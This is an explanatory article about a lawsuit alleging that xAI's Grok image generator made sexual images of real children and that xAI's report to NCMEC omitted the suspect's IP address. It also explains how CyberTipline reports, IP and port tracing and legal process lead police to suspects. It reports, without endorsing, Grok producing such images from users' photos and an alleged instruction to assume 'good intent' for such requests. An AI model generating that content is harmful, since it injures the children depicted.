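# The allegation that xAI withheld a suspect's IP address from investigators

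## How a company's report leads police to a suspect

In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers brought a class action in federal court in northern California against xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and renamed itself SpaceXAI that July. They alleged that the company's image generator had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that covers AI-made sexual images of an identifiable real child. Two more plaintiffs joined on 7 July. One of them, a Wyoming woman, alleges that xAI reported the Grok user who had made such images of her but left out the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection at a given moment. The complaint, as described in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), alleges that investigators asked for the address more than once and did not get it. In April xAI's head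 of government affairs for the Americas, Wifredo Fernández (2026), had told the Senate that the company's reports now included IP addresses.

American police learn of most such cases through the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run since 1998. Federal law requires an online provider that becomes aware of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the tipline. *Lost and Exploited*, the Senate subcommittee testimony of NCMEC's vice president for analysis (Shehan, 2026), calls the tipline the largest source of leads on child sexual exploitation for police in the United States and abroad. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 170,000 from members of the public and the rest from just over 300 companies.

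### From detection to a search warrant

The process starts when a company's software or staff notice suspicious content. Companies usually detect known material by checking files against a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files that analysts have already confirmed as CSAM. NCMEC shares more than 12 million of these hashes with 78 companies. A newly generated image doesn't match any hash on the list, so an AI company has to rely on human reviewers and on classifiers that estimate what a user is requesting or what an image shows.

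The company then sends a CyberTipline report, by hand through a web form or automatically from its own systems. The form has room for the files and details of the user, and tick-boxes for facts such as whether a person at the company has viewed the file and whether AI generated it. For the Stanford study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people from platforms, NCMEC, police forces and the courts. One of their main findings was that many companies leave important parts of the form empty or fill them in wrongly.

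NCMEC's main job at this point is to work out where the user is. If the report contains an IP address, this takes moments, because public records and commercial databases link each block of addresses to an internet provider and a rough area. This does not identify the user, but it usually reveals the country and often the state. More than three quarters of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States. Of the roughly two million traced to the US, 1.9 million were linked to a particular state. NCMEC could not determine the state for another 153,000 and left those to federal agencies. Chuck Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC in March that location data is "especially crucial" because without it NCMEC cannot tell which agency should have the case.

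Most reports that point to a state go to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which train and support local police in this work. A task force reads the report and either investigates it, passes it to a local department or drops it. The task forces have to be selective because they receive so many reports. In 2023 they received 908,762, and NCMEC considered about 74% of them actionable, meaning they contained enough information about a person or place for police to open an investigation. Grossman and colleagues found estimates of between 5% and 7.6% for the share of reports that end in an arrest.

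Two federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Wyoming, have held that NCMEC and the police need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has opened. Other appeals courts disagree, but many police forces now get a warrant anyway, and an automated report can remain unopened until they do.

Next, investigators use a subpoena, court order or search warrant to compel a company to hand over data that can identify the account's user. Once they have a name and address, they check who lives there, ask a judge for a warrant to search the home, and look for evidence on phones and computers.

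In a Pennsylvania case from the spring of 2026, xAI's own reports led police to a suspect. According to the Bucks County district attorney, xAI's automated reports flagged 37 image files that a user had uploaded or shared through Grok between 15 and 25 April. NCMEC forwarded seven tips in May. Detectives traced the account's email and IP addresses to a house through subscriber records. They searched it around the start of June, five or six weeks after the last of the flagged files, and found a phone with Grok logged in to the flagged account. The man now faces county felony charges, although the headline of WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026) calls them federal.

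### How an IP address becomes a name

Every connection to a website comes from an IP address, which the website uses to send back the page. A home internet provider assigns each customer one address, which all the phones and laptops in the house usually share. The provider logs which customer had which address and when, and the website can record the address each visitor connects from. Investigators have to combine the website's record of what an account did and from which address with the provider's record of who was paying for that address at the time.

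In an invented example, an image service reports an account and supplies an IP address, 203.0.113.45, a time, 02:14:07 UTC on 12 March 2026, and a port number, 51,824. A port is a number up to 65,535 that a router attaches to each connection to distinguish it from the others open at the same time. A lookup shows that the address belongs to an internet provider in Ohio, so the report goes to Ohio's task force, and a detective there serves a subpoena on the provider. The provider has more customers than addresses, so it has 64 households share this one and gives each its own block of 1,008 ports. Port 51,824 falls in the block from 51,424 to 52,431, which was assigned to a single household at 02:14:07. The provider sends back the account holder's name, street address and phone number.

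Without the port number, the same subpoena produces 64 households. No judge will sign 64 search warrants on that basis, but the detective may still be able to narrow the list. If the account also connected on another day from a different shared address, only one household may appear on both lists. Address sharing is normal on mobile networks and increasingly common on home connections, which is why port numbers appear in the promises companies made to the Senate in 2026. Meta, Snapchat, Roblox and Grindr all promised to add them to their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Meta said this would help police locate users. The committee's summary of xAI's changes mentions IP addresses and session data but not port numbers, which doesn't establish whether xAI sends them.

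The time matters just as much, because providers move addresses from one customer to another. Without it, the Ohio provider could only list every customer in its logs who had held the address. A wrong time may be worse than none, because it could lead the provider to name an innocent household. In the example, 02:14 was 10:14 p.m. on 11 March in Ohio, so a clerk who mistook 02:14 for local time would look up who held the address four hours after the actual time.

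Sometimes a trace fails even when the report is complete. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another company's computers, so the image service sees only that company's address. Police can go to the VPN company, but it may be abroad, and some VPN companies deliberately keep no logs. Home internet providers also delete their logs. No general US law requires them to keep records of who had which address, and retention periods vary by provider. An address that police could have traced to a house in March may be untraceable by autumn, so a slow answer from the reporting company can permanently prevent the trace.

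Even a perfect trace identifies only an internet connection, not the person using it. The subscriber is whoever pays the bill, but the user might be a spouse, a teenager, a lodger, a guest, or a neighbour who knows the Wi-Fi password. This is why the search of the house matters so much, and why the logged-in phone in Pennsylvania was stronger evidence than the subscriber record that had led detectives to the house.

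### Other data, and what makes a report actionable

An IP address is only one way to find someone. NCMEC's *Reporting by Online Platforms* lists what the most useful reports contain: the user's name, username, email address, phone number and date of birth; IP addresses with ports, dates and times; the files; and enough of any conversation to show what was going on. With an email address, police can go to the email company, which may hold a recovery phone number and its own list of IP addresses. A phone number leads to a mobile carrier, and a card payment to a bank that has checked its customer's identity. A device identifier is less useful at the start, but it can later tie a seized phone to the account. None of these is certain to identify someone, since people open email accounts under false names and buy prepaid phones for cash, and following each one usually requires another round of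 legal process with another company.

Pictures can also reveal a location. Shehan described a February 2026 report in which data embedded in the image files pointed to a house in Louisiana. Police identified the victim and arrested a suspect within five hours of NCMEC's referral. In two other cases, analysts used a logo on a sports uniform and a phone number on a T-shirt.

The harm from a missing IP address therefore depends on what else is in the report. If the report includes a working email address, police may lose only the time an extra subpoena or two takes. If it includes nothing else about the user, police have only a file and the name of the company that sent it, and they can proceed only by asking that company for more information.

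NCMEC marks a report as a "referral" when it contains enough for police to consider investigating, and otherwise as "informational". Some police agencies have chosen not to receive informational reports. The share of informational reports is a poor measure of how often addresses are missing, because NCMEC also uses the label for reports with no apparent link to child exploitation and for widely shared images that people pass on in outrage or as a joke. In 2024 about 22% of reports were informational, and the figure would have been about 46% if Meta had not started to bundle some of its reports together. A closer measure is the share of companies' reports that gave NCMEC too little information to work out where the offence had happened, which was more than 10% in 2025.

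Companies send reports without useful information for different reasons. Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning training data, and none were actionable. Its representative told NCMEC that Amazon had deliberately designed the system not to keep information about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. A subpoena to Amazon for those users' details would presumably have produced nothing. (Amazon later concluded that 99.6% of the reports were false alarms.) The dating app Grindr, by contrast, could obtain data it had left out. Only 4% of its reports in 2025 contained any location information, down from 35% the year before, but by August 2026 it had resent about 7,000 of them with IP and location data added, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's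 *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

### What an AI image service holds

A company that merely stores files knows that a certain account uploaded a certain picture at a certain time. It generally has no idea how the picture came about. With a hosted image generator, the offence can take place on the company's own machines: the user uploads a photograph, types an instruction, gets a result and tries again. The company is in a position to record all of it. (A developer that releases a model for people to run on their own computers, as Stability AI, the other defendant in the lawsuit, does with Stable Diffusion, generally sees none of it.)

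The uploaded photograph may show who the child is, and may still contain the location data that a phone embeds. But it can be years old, in which case it shows where the child once was and little about where the user is now. The picture may also be innocent, so that an officer would see no crime without the prompts and outputs, which show what the user was trying to get and what the AI produced. Of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI that NCMEC received in 2025, more than 133,000 did not contain enough information for it to tell how anyone had used the AI.

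Police trace an account to a person through session records, which show when and from where the account was active. Someone who makes hundreds of images over several weeks may connect from home, from work and from a phone, and may forget to switch on the VPN once. Each connection gives police another chance to identify a subscriber. Fernández wrote that xAI's reports include IP addresses and session data, along with names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them, and that xAI preserves this data for 12 months. According to NCMEC's August 2026 update, the company's reports now also include prompts where applicable.

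The same update describes the address in xAI's reports as a "registration or login" IP address. That is not always the address police want, because a person can sign up in one place, stay logged in for months and make the images somewhere else. Grossman and colleagues suggest that police might usefully tell a platform, for example, that nobody is investigating its reports because they contain the addresses from which users logged in and not those from which they uploaded the files. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says xAI left out the IP address where the images were created. A company could truthfully state that its reports contain IP addresses even if they lacked that one.

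## What the plaintiffs say xAI withheld

The accusation that xAI kept information from the police seems to have entered the lawsuit nearly four months after it began. Lieff Cabraser filed the original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in San Jose on 16 March for three plaintiffs, naming only two xAI companies as defendants. The summary in Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026) is about how xAI designed and sold Grok's image tools. The plaintiffs objected to a "Spicy Mode" that xAI advertised to attract users, an instruction telling the model to assume "good intent" when someone wrote "teenage" or "girl", and the lack of safeguards that they said every other major AI company had. The summary does not mention CyberTipline reports or police investigations. That part of the case came with the amended complaint, which MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging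 Grok made sexual images of them* (2026) dates to 7 July, and with the Wyoming woman suing as Jane Doe 4.

The account below is based on the statement her lawyers released when they filed the amended complaint and on press reports about it, not on the complaint itself. The lawyers and reporters mostly agree about what happened to her but differ on what investigators asked xAI for, and some of those differences affect how serious the accusation is.

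The amended complaint also added a Wisconsin plaintiff, Jane Doe 5, who alleges that an adult relative of a classmate used Grok to make CSAM from a photograph of her at her eighth-grade graduation. The plaintiffs also sued Stability AI, alleging that its models powered the app that someone used to make images of the three Tennessee teenagers. Stability AI told NPR that it had "implemented robust safeguards".

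### From the photograph to the search

Jane Doe 4, who is in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos of her from one photograph taken when she was about 11, and that he traded them online. xAI sent NCMEC a report in February 2026. According to Michigan Public, which carried NPR's article on the complaint, this was the only report xAI made about her, and it came when the stepfather asked Grok for an image of a violent sexual assault.

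Investigators then asked xAI for more information and, the plaintiffs allege, received no reply. Police later identified the stepfather, searched his devices and charged him with child exploitation offences. He died by suicide two days later. His death ended the possibility of a criminal trial, where prosecutors might have had to produce xAI's report and their correspondence with the company.

February is the only date anyone has published for these events. The search must have happened before 7 July, when the amended complaint described it. *Incident 1643* (2026), an AI Incident Database entry based on a Washington Post article of 15 August, includes an editors' note that a more specific chronology could make it easier to identify the victim. That is a good reason for vagueness, but it means nobody outside the case can work out how long xAI was silent, or how much of the time between the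 report and the search was due to that silence.

No one has explained how the police found the suspect. If xAI never supplied the IP address, they must have found him some other way. He was trading images on social media, so another company may have reported him. xAI's report may also have contained an email address or username that detectives could follow. Or xAI may have eventually answered. Lieff Cabraser says the company "did not respond" but also that this held up the investigation "for weeks", which would fit either a late reply or detectives identifying him without one. The missing IP address may have made little difference if detectives could follow an email address from the original report, but if they had to wait for an unrelated tip from another company, they may have come close to never finding him.

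The plaintiffs say the missing information would have helped police identify the stepfather quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal to Jane Doe 4, because a man who is still free and still has his account can make more images and send them to more people, and nobody can recall an image once others have copied it. Her lawyers say she now lives in fear that the images will keep circulating.

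How much harm the delay did depends on how many of the roughly 7,000 images the stepfather made or traded after the February report, and on whether xAI closed his account when it sent the report. None of the published accounts includes either fact. The plaintiffs have a much stronger grievance if he kept using Grok for weeks after xAI flagged him than if he had made nearly all the images by then and lost access the same day. xAI should be able to answer both questions from its own records.

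### What was in the February report

Lieff Cabraser says that the only picture in the report was the original photograph, which was lawful, and that the report left out all the AI-generated images and the IP address "where these images were created".

The plaintiffs' lawyers present the report as close to useless because it lacked both the images and the suspect's IP address. Without the images, an overloaded task force would have seen only an ordinary picture of a child and could easily have given the report low priority. The report would also have been a weak basis for a search warrant, since a judge has to be satisfied that there is probably evidence of a crime to find. Even an officer who realised how serious the matter was would not have known where to look without the address.

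The report may have been more useful than that. If xAI included the text of the stepfather's request, an officer would have understood immediately what the photograph was for. The complaint describes the request, but the plaintiffs could have learned of it from the report, the later search of his devices or the police. The published accounts don't mention whether the report gave a name, an email address or any other detail that detectives could have followed up.

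A report could also end up with only the original photograph for a fairly innocent reason. If xAI's software blocked the February request before Grok produced anything, the uploaded photograph would be the only picture connected with the event that triggered the report, and an automated system might attach only that. The plaintiffs would presumably reply that the company should have checked the rest of the account, where it would have found the other images. That is a good reply if the images were already there. The claim that xAI omitted "every one" of them is therefore much stronger if the stepfather had made thousands by February than if he made most of them afterwards. But if he made most of them afterwards, xAI would have to explain why a user it had already reported could go on to make thousands of images without prompting another report.

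The plaintiffs allege that xAI provided one report and one lawful photograph for about 7,000 images and videos, which looks bad for xAI on either reading. The Pennsylvania case shows that xAI could send police usable information. However, the comparison is not fair, because those files came two months later and xAI has said that it improved its reports during the spring.

The accounts also differ on which IP address xAI allegedly withheld. Lieff Cabraser refers specifically to the address from which the stepfather made the images, while Michigan Public refers to his IP address in general. If the report contained the address he had used to sign up, the law firm's statement would still be true, but Michigan Public's would be wrong, and police would have had something to trace.

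If these claims were false, that would be easy to expose, because they describe a single document that xAI sent to NCMEC, and the investigators who worked from it should have it too. Lawyers who sign a federal complaint also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. This doesn't prove that the description is right, but it makes an outright fabrication less likely than an accurate description that leaves out something helpful to xAI.

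### Who asked for the address, and how often

The allegation that xAI ignored investigators is harder to check, because it depends on messages that nobody has published. Descriptions of the allegation also vary. CyberScoop's July article reported that xAI had not responded to law enforcement. Its later article about a different lawsuit, *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, mentioned the case in passing and used a stronger verb.

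| Account | Who asked | What they wanted | How often | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieff Cabraser | "investigators" | location information | "repeated requests" | did not respond |
| Michigan Public | "officials" | the IP address | more than once | did not share it with NCMEC or police |
| CyberScoop, July | "law enforcement" | the generated images and IP address information | not stated | did not respond |
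| CyberScoop, later article | not stated | information that would have helped identify the stepfather | not stated | "withheld" it |

None of these accounts gives the number or dates of the requests, or identifies the person or agency that sent them. According to Michigan Public, the complaint names the Wyoming Division of Criminal Investigation, which runs the state's task force on internet crimes against children, as one of the agencies involved. Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*, which summarises the Washington Post's article, mentions both state and local officers at the search but not the IP address or the requests. The requests could therefore have come from the state task force or a local department, and the word "officials" could also include NCMEC's staff.

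If NCMEC was among them, its request to xAI for the missing details would have been informal, because NCMEC cannot issue a subpoena. The police could also have asked informally, but they had the power to compel an answer.

Only CyberScoop reports that investigators asked for the generated images as well as the IP address. If so, the law protects the two kinds of data differently. Police can generally use a subpoena to compel a company to hand over the IP address behind an account, but they need a warrant for the content a user has stored there. A company might hesitate over a request for thousands of illegal images but have much less reason to hesitate over an address. xAI could still have replied to explain which documents it needed.

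Changing "did not respond" to "withheld" goes beyond the evidence. A company can fail to respond because it has decided not to help, nobody is reading the inbox, or the message went to the wrong department. "Withheld" suggests that somebody at xAI saw the request and chose not to hand over the data, and nobody has published evidence of such a choice. Even Jane Doe 4's statement describes silence: "When law enforcement came looking for the perpetrator, xAI went silent."

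Jane Doe 4 is unlikely to have seen the correspondence herself, at least while it was taking place. The most likely source for the allegation is the police. Annika Martin of Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told NPR that officers had talked to Jane Doe 4 about the case and had told her that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other AI models. If they also told her about the unanswered requests, the information is second-hand but comes from people who were in a position to know. Those officers also had some interest in explaining why the investigation had been slow.

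### Why the form of the requests matters most

The most important missing detail is whether the investigators sent xAI an informal message, a subpoena or a warrant. A company has no obligation to answer a detective's email asking for an IP address. The Stored Communications Act, the federal law on when companies may give customer data to the government, also limits what they can hand over voluntarily, so a cautious company might insist on formal documents even when it wants to help. A subpoena has a deadline, and a court can enforce it. A judge issues a warrant only after finding good reason to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. A company that ignores a subpoena or a warrant risks being held in contempt.

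The meaning of xAI's silence therefore depends on what the detectives sent. If Wyoming detectives sent three emails and got no answer, xAI was unhelpful in a case involving a child's photograph, and many people would think badly of it. But the detectives could have switched to a subpoena after the first email, so they would be responsible for some of the delay. If they served a warrant and xAI ignored it for weeks, the company disobeyed a court, and the plaintiffs' accusation of obstruction would be much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. If they served a subpoena, whether xAI broke a rule would depend on the deadline. Recipients often have a couple of weeks to reply, so an investigation could stall "for weeks" without anyone breaking a rule.

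The company's description of its policy makes the same distinction. Fernández told the Senate that xAI works with law enforcement "pursuant to appropriate legal process". A company could honestly say this while leaving every informal request unanswered, but not while ignoring warrants.

Investigators have obtained Grok data through a formal demand in at least one other case. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* describes an investigation of a man who allegedly made more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. The FBI obtained a search warrant addressed to X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns, and got details of the prompts the man had typed. The case shows that the data existed and that investigators could get it with a warrant, but it is little evidence of how xAI treats a state task force, because the victim was an adult and the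 investigators were federal agents.

The plaintiffs' wording makes it seem more likely than not that the police sent xAI informal requests rather than a warrant. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote of "requests", and both news organisations that described the exchange used the same word or its verb. One of the lawyers, Vanessa Baehr-Jones, spent nearly ten years as a federal prosecutor trying child sex offence and trafficking cases, and would know the difference between a request and a warrant. If xAI had ignored a warrant, that would have been the most damaging fact in the announcement, and it would be odd for nobody to mention it. The inference is weak, however, because press statements often simplify and the police may not have told Jane Doe 4 what kind of document they had sent.

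The dates of the requests would help too. If they all came in February and March, xAI may have been slow to deal with a problem it was still fixing. Requests still unanswered in May would be harder to excuse, because xAI had told a Senate committee chairman in April that it now routinely provided this sort of information.

### From a poor report to obstruction

The plaintiffs first use Jane Doe 4's case as an example of a pattern. Lieff Cabraser says xAI repeatedly failed to report Grok-generated CSAM properly, cites a finding by NCMEC that 90% of the company's reports were not actionable, and presents her case as an illustration of what that meant for one victim. The two pieces of evidence support each other. A single bad report could be a glitch, but if most of xAI's reports lacked the details police needed, it is easier to believe that this one did. Her case adds an account of what happened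 to a particular victim, which the 90% figure can't provide.

The plaintiffs also use the case to accuse xAI of obstructing a police investigation. The pattern of unusable reports helps them less here, and may even hurt. If nine in ten of xAI's reports were unusable, the omissions in the February report were probably normal for the company's system. That would be evidence of carelessness, or of a decision to spend little on reporting, but not that anyone at xAI was trying to protect this user or frustrate this investigation. The obstruction accusation has to rest mainly on the claim that xAI did nothing after investigators told it what was missing.

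The plaintiffs' argument is most persuasive when they lay out the whole sequence. xAI made the images on its own systems, for a user with an account, over connections that it could log. By February it knew enough about him to file a report. It then allegedly sent the only picture that was legal, left out the information that would have located him, and didn't reply when the police followed up to ask for it, though answering would have taken an employee a few minutes. "They had everything they needed," Jane Doe 4 said in her statement, and she is probably right if xAI kept ordinary connection logs.

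Her lawyers connect this to the rest of the lawsuit by arguing that xAI put growth ahead of safety. Martin accused both xAI and Stability AI of a "reckless business decision" to release tools they knew could produce CSAM. On that view, a company that had not spent money to prevent the images would not have spent much on reporting them either. This is a coherent explanation based on neglect, and it doesn't require anyone at xAI to have wanted the stepfather to escape.

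The word "obstructed" comes from the lawyers' announcement. Neither Michigan Public nor CyberScoop used it when describing the complaint, and the published lists of the plaintiffs' legal claims include negligence, defective design and benefiting from sex trafficking, but not obstruction. The word seems to be a description of xAI's conduct meant to strengthen those claims.

Nobody else involved has publicly confirmed or denied any of this so far. NCMEC declined to comment on the case and referred NPR to law enforcement, and the Wyoming Division of Criminal Investigation did not reply. Such organizations rarely discuss individual investigations. xAI did not respond to NPR, or to CyberScoop, either in July or when the site asked about the later lawsuit. Engadget asked xAI for comment in August and published its article without a reply.

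## What xAI says and what NCMEC's records show

xAI had still not denied the Wyoming allegation in the press by early December 2026, and its lawyers could contest the lawsuit for months without doing so. A company that wants a judge to dismiss a case usually argues that the claims fail even if every fact in the complaint is true, so it doesn't have to take a position on what it sent to NCMEC or how it treated the police.

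xAI has fought a separate class action by women who say Grok users made sexual deepfakes of them. It tried to force the plaintiffs to reveal their names, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, and later tried to have the case paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. It lost both times, and neither dispute was about reports to NCMEC.

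Two statements from January 2026 come closest to a general denial. X's safety team wrote that it removes CSAM, suspends accounts and works with law enforcement "as necessary", as quoted in California Insider's *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s xAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexually Explicit Images*. Musk posted that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero", according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). Both statements came before the February report, so neither was a response to the plaintiffs' claims about it. xAI moved away from Musk's position in July, when it sued a user for allegedly making CSAM with Grok.

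### The letter to the Senate

xAI gives its side most fully in the letter that Fernández (2026) sent to Grassley on 22 April, eleven weeks before the plaintiffs made their allegation. He was replying to questions that Grassley (2026) had put to Musk two weeks earlier. Grassley asked what feedback NCMEC had given xAI, what the company had done to improve its reports in 2026, and what it had done about location information in particular. Grassley also passed on NCMEC's view that the reports had improved but could improve further, and invited xAI to say if it disagreed.

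Fernández did not dispute the main criticism of xAI but confirmed it in gentler language, saying that NCMEC had told the company in late 2025 that xAI's reports lacked details that would make them more useful to police. Meta, also responding to criticism from NCMEC, told Grassley that the facts were "more complete and nuanced" than NCMEC had suggested.

He said xAI promptly arranged a meeting with NCMEC and, by 10 January 2026, had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information. It had also rebuilt its reporting software so that new reports would include what NCMEC had asked for. xAI also promised to keep data for 12 months and to help police who used "appropriate legal process".

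This is a decent defence against the charge that xAI did not care whether the police caught anyone. If NCMEC first complained in late 2025, the company took at most a few months to fix its old reports. It went back over the records of 28,255 people, which a company trying to shield its users would be unlikely to do, even if the process was mostly automated. xAI could also point out that it reported the stepfather in the first place. If it had wanted to protect him, it could have sent nothing, and the police might never have known that it had noticed him.

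However, Fernández wrote that the rebuilt software had covered every report since the start of 2026, and xAI sent its report about Jane Doe 4 in February. If the plaintiffs are right about that report, either the new system failed in her case or it did not yet include IP addresses. xAI also can't claim it was unaware of the problem, because by its own account NCMEC had told the company only a few months earlier that its reports contained too little about the people in them.

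### Whether every report in 2026 had an IP address

Fernández wrote that "every report submitted in 2026 contains the enhanced dataset". He then wrote that the dataset includes names, email addresses, and phone numbers "where available". In the next sentence, he wrote that xAI "has also enhanced its reports to include IP addresses and session data", but he gave no date for this change.

The letter could mean that every report since 1 January had an IP address, as a quick reader would probably assume, or that xAI added names and contact details in January and IP addresses at some point between then and 22 April. If the first reading is correct, the letter and the plaintiffs' account of the February report cannot both be right. Under the second, a report from February could lack an IP address without contradicting the letter.

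Some evidence supports the earlier date. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC told Grassley that the reports xAI resubmitted contained location information, and Fernández wrote that xAI had finished resubmitting them by 10 January. It would be strange for a company to add locations to old reports in January and then leave them out of new ones in February. However, the "location information" could be a country or city that xAI had on file for the user rather than an IP address. That would be enough to tell NCMEC roughly where a report belonged but not enough to find a house.

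The later date seems more likely. Grassley had asked specifically about location, so the best answer would have been that every report in 2026 had an IP address. Fernández made that kind of claim about the other details but not about IP addresses. People choose their words carefully in a letter to a Senate committee chairman, so the simplest explanation is that he could not make that claim about IP addresses.

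NCMEC's August update also suggests that some of xAI's reports lacked IP addresses. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC found that xAI was now including location information in "the majority of reports". That could mean 51% or 95%, and NCMEC may have left out addresses that belonged to VPN companies. Even so, NCMEC can get at least a rough location from almost any IP address, so it would be odd to say "the majority" rather than "nearly all" if xAI had put an IP address in every report for eight months.

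The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of xAI's letter, published in June, is only weak evidence that xAI was still working on IP addresses. It lists them among the updates that xAI "is making", but it also lists the rebuilt software, which Fernández had described as finished. The committee's staff seem to have used the same phrase for most of the companies without thinking much about the tense.

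The table compares the letter with several things that the February report might have contained or lacked.

| The February report | If xAI added IP addresses after February | If every 2026 report had an IP address |
|---|---|---|
| Had an email address but no IP address | Consistent with the letter | Contradicts the letter |
| Had the IP address from sign-up but not the one used to make the images | Consistent | Consistent on IP addresses, but hard to square with "session data" |
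| Had no name, email address or phone number, although xAI held them | Contradicts the letter | Contradicts the letter |
| Had none of the AI-generated images | Consistent | Consistent |

The third row is the most dangerous for xAI because Fernández's promise about names and contact details has a clear start date and covers every report. If xAI had the stepfather's email address on file and left it out of the February report, Fernández told the Senate something untrue. If the report did include the address, it is consistent with the letter on this point.

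As the last row shows, the letter does little to answer the other half of the complaint about the report. Fernández did not mention generated images. The committee's summary of NCMEC's August update mentions prompts but not the images Grok produced. xAI may have been sending those images all along, in which case there was nothing to fix. If it was not, the omission the plaintiffs describe could have continued even after xAI made all the improvements it told the Senate about.

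Fernández's statement about keeping data has a similar gap. He wrote that xAI preserves "this data" for 12 months, just after listing the details it puts in its reports. If the February report contained the IP address, xAI should still have had it when investigators asked, and should have it until February 2027. If xAI left the address out, it is less clear that the promise covers it, and xAI could have lost the address if it saved only what it reported. xAI has not suggested that this happened, and a company that keeps session data would normally have the address in its logs for some time.

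### NCMEC's account of 2025

NCMEC gave Grassley its own account of xAI on 16 March, the day the three Tennessee teenagers filed their lawsuit. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC originally considered more than 90% of them not actionable because they contained too little information about the user. NCMEC met xAI's staff about the problem but was "forced to escalate the situation to X Corp.", the xAI subsidiary that runs the social network X. After X Corp. stepped in, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more information about the users, including their locations.

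Grassley wrote that his staff had contacted NCMEC on five days between 27 March and 6 April to ask further questions and confirm that the information was accurate.

NCMEC and xAI agree on most of what happened: the reports lacked important details, the two organisations met, and xAI then sent fuller versions. Their totals are also compatible. If the 28,255 users in Fernández's letter account for all of the 2025 reports, xAI sent an average of nearly five reports per user. That is plausible, since NCMEC forwarded seven tips about the one suspect in Pennsylvania.

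The two versions differ mainly on how willing xAI was to fix the problem. In Fernández's version, the company heard the feedback, promptly arranged a meeting and fixed the problem. He left out the escalation to X Corp. In NCMEC's version, the meeting was not enough, and xAI acted only after another company intervened. Both could be literally true if xAI arranged the meeting quickly but was slow to act afterwards. NCMEC's version is probably more complete, because xAI had an obvious reason to leave out the embarrassing escalation and Fernández did not dispute NCMEC's version when Grassley invited him to.

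If Fernández is right that the feedback came in late 2025, however, the delay can't have been very long, because the complaint, the meeting, the escalation and the resubmission would all have to fit into the few months before 10 January. The committee's summary gives only the year of the meeting, 2025, so NCMEC may have raised the problem earlier than he suggested.

xAI's absence from NCMEC's list of "poor reporter" companies also counts in its favor. The list, which NCMEC gave Grassley, names companies that sent more than 100 reports in 2025 and gave no location for a suspect or child in at least half of them. The most likely explanation for xAI's absence is that NCMEC counted the improved versions of its reports, because it made the list after xAI had resubmitted them. Alternatively, many of the original reports may have had a location but lacked other details about the user. In that case,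 the 90% figure would be evidence that xAI's reports were bad, but not that they usually lacked IP addresses.

Resubmitting a poor report does not undo all the harm it caused. A report from February 2025 could have been almost a year old when xAI sent the fuller version. By then, the internet provider might have deleted its logs, and the suspect might have gone on making or trading images for months. A name or an email address stays useful for longer, so the new versions would still have been worth having. It is not known how many of them led police to anyone.

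By August, NCMEC was describing much better reporting from xAI. The company's reports now included the user's name, date of birth, email address, screen name and account number, along with the IP address from registration or login. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC wrote that all eight companies in Grassley's inquiry had "constructively engaged" with it.

The August update does not make clear when xAI made each of these changes. The committee presents everything on the list, including the resubmission of old reports, as done "following Grassley's oversight". But NCMEC described that resubmission in March, before Grassley first wrote to xAI, and Fernández dated it to January. Unless xAI resubmitted its reports a second time, the committee credited Grassley with something that happened before his inquiry. The change concerning IP addresses, which is on the same list, could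 therefore date from January, the summer or any time in between.

### How the plaintiffs use the 90% figure

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser change what NCMEC's figure means. They say NCMEC had found by early 2026 that 90% of xAI's reports were not actionable because xAI "declined to include" information that would help police find the perpetrators.

The law firm's statement leaves out that xAI later resubmitted the reports. The committee's summary uses the word "originally" and goes on to describe the fuller versions. The firm did not exaggerate the number, which NCMEC put at more than 90%, but someone who read only its statement would think that nine in ten of xAI's reports were still useless in 2026, even though xAI had at least partly corrected the problem.

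"Declined" is also stronger than what NCMEC told the committee, which was that the reports were not actionable "due to limited user information". The word implies that xAI chose not to provide the information, but bad software could have had the same result. The plaintiffs have some support for the word, since NCMEC had to go to X Corp. after its meeting with xAI failed to solve the problem. Between that meeting and X Corp.'s intervention, xAI knew what NCMEC wanted and was not providing it. That doesn't explain why the information was missing from the reports in the first place.

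The 90% figure also doesn't cover the report about Jane Doe 4. NCMEC was describing reports from 2025, and xAI sent the report about her in February 2026, after it said it had rebuilt its software. Her lawyers present her case as an example of the earlier pattern. If they describe the report accurately, it would be better evidence that xAI's repairs did not work, or that the company overstated them to the Senate. That may be a more serious accusation than the one they make now, because xAI would have repeated the mistake after NCMEC had pointed it out.

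### Why an average cannot show what one report contained

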